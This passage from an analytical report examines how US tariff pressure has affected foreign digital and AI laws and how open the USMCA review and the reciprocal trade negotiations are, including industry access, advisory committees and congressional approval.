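South Korea went further, promising in a joint fact sheet issued after the two presidents met that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in its digital laws, including rules for online platforms. It also agreed to make it easier to transfer location data abroad, which had long been a source of friction. But its government's main platform bill was still in dispute in March 2026. The United States objected to the bill although it was narrower than the EU's law and dealt mostly with how platforms treat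 the merchants who sell through them. Greer has reportedly warned that South Korea could face a trade investigation if it pursues digital regulation.

### Whether tariff pressure has changed any AI law

The evidence varies a good deal by type of law. The table combines cases from Giardini and CSIS with the Canadian ones. In most cases in the middle column, a government acted during a trade dispute without giving the dispute as its reason.

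| Kind of law | Dropped, suspended or delayed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Digital taxes | Canada's tax; Pakistan's 5 percent tax on foreign firms; India's 6 percent levy on online advertising | British and Malaysian taxes |
| Competition | EU fines on Google, Apple and Meta, reportedly delayed; a Chinese investigation of Google, reportedly dropped | EU's Digital Markets Act; Brazil's bill |
| Content and culture | Canada's streaming payments; a Swiss draft law on platforms, published late | EU's Digital Services Act; Britain's Online Safety Act; Canada's discoverability plans |
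| AI | A planned British law, reportedly delayed | EU's AI Act; South Korea's AI Basic Act |

The case is strongest for taxes. Giardini compared the eight months before a February 2025 White House memorandum on foreign digital policy with the eight months after it. A global database of digital policy recorded 2,428 developments in the first period and 2,328 in the second, a fall of about 4 percent. Developments on direct taxes on digital companies fell by more than half, and those on restrictions on moving data abroad fell by about a quarter.

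Something specific to taxes and data therefore seems to have changed, and the memorandum is an obvious possible explanation. But Giardini declines to infer a cause, and the comparison lacks a control group of countries that faced no pressure. India had removed another digital levy in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so some governments were already moving in this direction. The United States had also applied pressure before, when the first Trump administration investigated eleven digital services taxes and threatened tariffs over seven.

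Britain's delay of its planned AI law is the nearest thing to a success for tariff pressure on AI laws. Giardini reports that the government postponed the law to align with the United States. But Britain could have wanted to match American policy or attract American companies without fearing a tariff, and the published terms of its trade deal do not mention an AI bill. Britain still had no dedicated AI law in December 2026.

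In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. American officials had been attacking European AI regulation as excessive, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Tariff pressure may have contributed, but the Commission would probably have proposed the delay anyway. When EU officials limited access to source code under the AI Act, they cited a trade commitment that came from the EU's own digital trade agreement, not from an American threat.

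South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, despite the country's earlier promise about digital barriers. The act makes some foreign AI companies appoint a local representative, a requirement that American officials might call a barrier.

Warren's complaint extends beyond laws with "AI" in the title, since regulators pursued Grok mainly under laws on online content and privacy. If the United States had persuaded Britain to exempt AI image generators from the Online Safety Act, it would have weakened British oversight of AI without changing any AI law.

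## How much the public can see of trade negotiations

By the time Greer reported to Congress in December 2025, anyone could read what technology companies had asked for in the USMCA review, but finding out what USTR has done with those requests is much harder. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office charged in 2023 that trade officials give corporate lobbyists "unfettered access" while negotiating in secret from everyone else. That charge is weak for the opening stage of the review and becomes stronger as a request gets closer to being in a signed text.

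### Comments and the hearing

USTR opened its consultation on 17 September 2025, two weeks before the legal deadline, and allowed 45 days for comments instead of the usual 30. According to Greer, it received 1,514 comments and on 11 December published the full transcript of the three-day hearing that followed. A coalition of business groups later thanked him for a "transparent and inclusive" hearing in a letter published by the biofuel association Growth Energy (2026). Those groups want the agreement extended, but critics of the digital trade chapter also testified at the hearing.

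CCIA made its request on model weights in one of the public comments, where Public Citizen found it. A lobby group trying to hide the request would be unlikely to file it there, so this counts against the claim that companies use trade talks to hide their demands.

But a company can ask for more in a meeting than in a filing. The public also had to comment before any draft existed, so commenters couldn't point out, for example, that a proposed clause lacked an exception for investigations.

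### Private meetings with USTR

USTR's emails with technology companies become public only when someone requests them, and sometimes only after a lawsuit. Public Citizen requested them on 15 July 2025 and sued in February 2026 after receiving nothing. The first batch arrived nearly a year after the request. It has more than 200 pages but covers only the first two months of Trump's second term, according to Public Citizen's *New FOIA Disclosure Reveals Cozy Relationship Between Big Tech and Trump's Trade*.

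On 14 February 2025, CCIA wrote to USTR before a visit by South Korean trade ministers. It said it hoped "the issue we discussed can get on the agenda" and asked USTR to report back on any discussion of digital policy. A USTR official moved a meeting with Amazon about South Korean trade barriers to 25 February, the day before she left for Korea. USTR staff also asked industry groups for position papers to use against foreign digital regulations.

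These emails show that companies could influence what American officials raised with other governments. Public Citizen's conclusion that the industry is "effectively driving" trade policy goes further than the examples support. The group's account of the emails names Mexico among the countries discussed but does not mention source code or model weights. The emails predate the USMCA consultation by more than six months, so they cannot show what companies said privately about the review.

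Opponents of the digital trade rules had similar access under the Biden administration. In December 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested USTR's records, and within eight weeks it had received visitor logs and USTR's emails with Rethink Trade, Public Citizen and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. According to the Chamber, the emails refer to a channel on the messaging app Signal between a senior USTR aide and Lori Wallach, but USTR produced none of the messages. The Chamber says a later release of 223 pages included "heads up" emails alerting Warren's office to USTR's actions before the public knew.

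Under both administrations, the public learned about these contacts months or years later, from opponents who had the staff to pursue the records. Lobbyists also file quarterly reports, but they have to list only the agencies they contacted and the issues they raised, not which officials they met or what they asked for.

### Donations and the question in the July letter

In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky, Warren and Schakowsky asked about donations without alleging that anyone had traded a gift for source code secrecy.

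Some of the gifts are on record. Meta, Google and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped pay for the White House ballroom, according to *America's Tech Titans Join White House Science Council to Shape AI Strategy* (2026). In March 2026 Trump appointed Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to his council of science advisers. Oramas (2026) reports in *Trump Taps Zuckerberg, Huang, and Coinbase Co-Founder for Revamped Science Council* that critics noted several of the 13 appointees had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration committee. The council advises on science and technology, and neither account describes it as having a role in trade negotiations.

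Neither report connects a gift to a trade clause. The nearest connection is that Meta and Google both gave money for the ballroom and belong to CCIA, which asked for the promise on model weights. But the two companies also want favourable decisions on tariffs, competition cases and AI policy, so it is hard to tell from the gifts what they expected in return. There is also no public sign that USTR has adopted CCIA's request. Proving a bargain would require evidence such as a message that ties a donation to a clause.

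### The advisers who can see drafts

Some company representatives can see negotiating documents that the public cannot. Under the Trade Act of 1974, USTR and the Commerce Department run 15 industry advisory committees, including one for the digital economy. The *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* (U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR, 2026), renewed the week before Warren and Schakowsky's letter, calls for detailed advice from members on negotiating trade agreements. It makes the committee's records public, except those exempt under the Trade Act or the Freedom of Information Act.

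Each committee has up to 50 members and meets about six times a year, according to a notice inviting applications (USTR, 2026). Members represent the company or organisation that sponsors them and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering confidential trade information.

Suppose USTR drafts a promise not to require "disclosure" of model weights and shows it to the digital committee. An adviser from a cloud company could suggest changing "disclosure" to "disclosure or access", which would also stop regulators from examining the weights on the developer's own computers. A consumer group without a seat on the committee would not know the sentence existed, and the adviser could not tell the group about it.

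In March 2023, the American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System, Gain Access to Trade-Pact Texts* (2023) counted 479 advisers on 27 U.S. trade advisory committees and found that 401 of them (84 percent) represented business. Of the 16 advisers connected with technology, 14 represented corporate interests, including Amazon and Google. The group based its count on published names. The figures describe the previous term, and the mix may differ in the new four-year term.

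The entry rules still favour business. A union or non-profit group may apply, but it normally has to trade internationally or represent members who do. Officials can make an exception for a group whose members have a "demonstrated interest" in trade. They also consider whether an applicant can contribute to Trump's "America First Trade Policy". A civil rights group that wants audits of hiring software would struggle to meet these conditions. Unions have a separate Labor Advisory Committee.

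According to the American Economic Liberties Project, in 2023 advisers could read negotiating texts on a website, while members of Congress had to visit a secure room. Advisers may also hear about progress before the public does. Agri-Pulse's *USTR's weekly trade calls keeping farm sector updated on progress* describes weekly calls in which USTR has briefed its farm advisers.

For the USMCA review, Greer said most of the advisory committees supported an extension. He kept their reports confidential and offered the congressional committees only "high-level summaries". The public has not seen any advice the digital committee may have given on AI.

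### The closed report to Congress

The law that implements the USMCA required USTR to report to the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee at least 180 days before the July 2026 joint review. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) lists what the report had to cover, including "precise recommendations" and the views of the advisory committees. In early December 2025, USTR told the committees it would report orally in a closed session.

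Senators from both parties objected. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, said trade policy was "too important to be done in the dark", according to Agri-Pulse's *USTR tussles with lawmakers over report on USMCA review*. A spokesperson for the Republican Chuck Grassley said that Congress had intended the report to be in writing. In a letter on 16 December, Warren and fellow Democrats Ben Ray Luján and Tina Smith demanded a complete public report by 2 January and asked which outside groups had helped set the objectives (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

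Greer addressed the complaint in his opening remarks to the committees. "The statute does not require a written report," he said, and he promised to publish the remarks. He was right about the wording, since the law requires only that USTR "report". Congress could amend it to require a written report.

The senators had a good precedent, however. In July 2017 the first Trump administration published an 18-page list of its objectives for the talks that produced the USMCA. One objective was to stop governments from mandating the disclosure of source code, so the public knew more than a year before the three countries signed the agreement that the subject was on the agenda. Greer called the list of demands in his published remarks non-exhaustive, so the public cannot be sure that it covers every subject under negotiation.

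A former Democratic congressional aide told Agri-Pulse that USTR had already become less open under President Biden. The aide said Greer might share less than Robert Lighthizer, who held Greer's job in 2017, because Lighthizer needed Congress to approve the finished agreement and so had a reason to keep its members informed. Greer may not need a vote if he leaves the legal text unchanged.

Congress will be entitled to more information before the next joint review. At least 70 days before each annual meeting, USTR must tell the committees what it intends to propose and what progress it has made. On request, it must also give them any treaty text it plans to submit to Canada and Mexico at the meeting. The committees could learn about a clause on model weights before the other governments received it, though the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. USTR might argue that the duty doesn't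 cover text for a separate deal with one country.

### Which changes need a vote in Congress

Congress approved the USMCA in public. The three countries signed it in November 2018, and the House did not vote until 19 December 2019, so critics had more than a year to read Article 19.16. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that pressure from Congress helped produce a set of amendments that month. It reports that the House then approved the implementing bill by 385 votes to 41, and the Senate by 89 to 10 in January 2020.

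Under the fast-track law then in force, both houses of Congress had to accept or reject the bill without amendment, so a member who disliked the source code article would have had to vote against the entire agreement. That law expired in 2021.

A new clause could take effect with much less scrutiny. Congress must pass a bill if a revised USMCA requires changes to American law. But a promise not to demand model weights would probably require no such changes, because it would restrict future laws and no federal law now makes developers hand over their weights before release. Deleting Article 19.16 would probably not require any either. An administration could therefore argue that neither change needs a vote in Congress.

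House Democrats, including Schakowsky, wrote in 2025 that any revised agreement "will require approval by Congress", as quoted in Citizens Trade Campaign's *Congressional Democrats Spell Out Fixes Needed to North American Trade Deal* (2025). Courts have seldom ruled on whether trade agreements need that approval. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) finds broad acceptance of trade agreements that Congress approves, and considerable doubt about binding ones that rest on the president's own powers. Presidents of both parties have nonetheless concluded trade agreements without asking Congress for approval.

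A separate law, the Case-Zablocki Act, gives Congress and the public a right to see most agreements that never come to a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that each month the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts signed in the previous month, and must publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect. A side letter on AI could bind the United States for about four months before the public could read it.

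| Possible change | Vote in Congress | When the public must be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA amendment that changes American law | Required | Before the vote, as part of the legislative record |
| USMCA amendment that leaves American law unchanged | Disputed | Within 120 days of taking effect |
| Binding side letter, or separate deal with Canada or Mexico | Disputed | Within 120 days of taking effect |
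| Non-binding joint statement | Not required | Within 120 days of taking effect, if it is important to foreign policy or a senior member of a foreign affairs committee has asked for it |

In 2022 the United States and Canada settled a USMCA dispute with a memorandum that stated it was not binding under international law. In it, the United States agreed to suspend tariffs on Canadian solar products. The three USMCA governments could use a similar document to explain how they read Article 19.16.

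### The reciprocal trade agreements

The public first saw the terms of the Cambodian and Malaysian agreements when the negotiations were over. The White House released both texts in October 2025, and *Some Questions about the Cambodia and Malaysia Trade Deals* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025) reported the release that day. USTR posts the texts on its *Agreements on Reciprocal Trade* page. Public Citizen testified to Congress that USTR had published no drafts of the reciprocal agreements and had not consulted stakeholders. This is the best evidence for the charge of secrecy, because both agreements probably protect model weights.

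Congress has not voted on these agreements either. *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, examines which legal procedures the United States must complete before the agreements take effect. By June 2026 the administration had signed nine of them, all without a mandate from Congress, according to Appleton's *Reciprocal in Name Only* (2026).

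It may be even harder for the public to see how the United States enforces trade deals than how it negotiates them. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Congress Should Push for Transparency in the Enforcement of the New U.S* (2026) asks whether the U.S. Trade Representative will tell Congress or the public when it pursues a breach. If American officials privately told Malaysia that a planned AI safety rule was discriminatory, and Malaysia dropped the rule, there might be no public record of the exchange.

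The government does not always publish signed deals promptly. In February 2026 the State Department announced that it had completed, or would soon complete, 38 agreements on critical minerals. According to Public Citizen, which sued for the texts in August, the department has withheld most of them and has not named most of the partner countries.

### Laws and bills on openness

Congress has required early publication before, but only for particular kinds of agreement. The fast-track law that expired in 2021 made the president post the text of a trade agreement online 60 days before signing it. A 2023 law on trade with Taiwan applies the same rule to any further agreement from the talks that began in 2022. It also requires a vote in Congress and lets congressional committees review American proposals before Taiwan receives them. Biden signed the law but said he would disregard the committees'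 review where it interfered with his power to negotiate.

Broader proposals have not become law. A 2016 House bill, listed in GovInfo's *Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act*, would have made USTR publish American negotiating positions for every proposed trade agreement. The *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026* (Wyden, 2026) would require Congress to approve all binding trade agreements and give USTR an inspector general to investigate abuses. Wyden's summary does not mention publishing drafts. The bill would require a vote on a binding side letter about AI, but the public might still not see the text until negotiators had finished it.

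### Comparison with ordinary laws and regulations

A federal agency that wants to regulate AI normally has to publish a draft rule, accept comments on its wording and explain the final version, which a court can strike down. Trade negotiators are largely exempt from this process because they conduct foreign affairs. USTR sought comments on the USMCA, but it doesn't have to respond to them or publish a draft.

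Congress debates published bills and records its members' votes, but unlike USTR, it is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Public Citizen could sue under that law for Amazon's emails to USTR, but not for Amazon's emails to a senator. Congressional leaders can also add a provision to a large bill shortly before a vote, leaving little time for anyone to read it.

Negotiators have a good reason to keep some things secret. If USTR published the lowest offer it would accept, Canada and Mexico would not need to offer more. That reason does not apply to a draft clause USTR has already sent to both governments. Negotiators might reply that publishing drafts makes compromise harder, because groups that stand to lose can protest before a deal is finished. Opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws could protest that early in 2025 because it was in a published bill.
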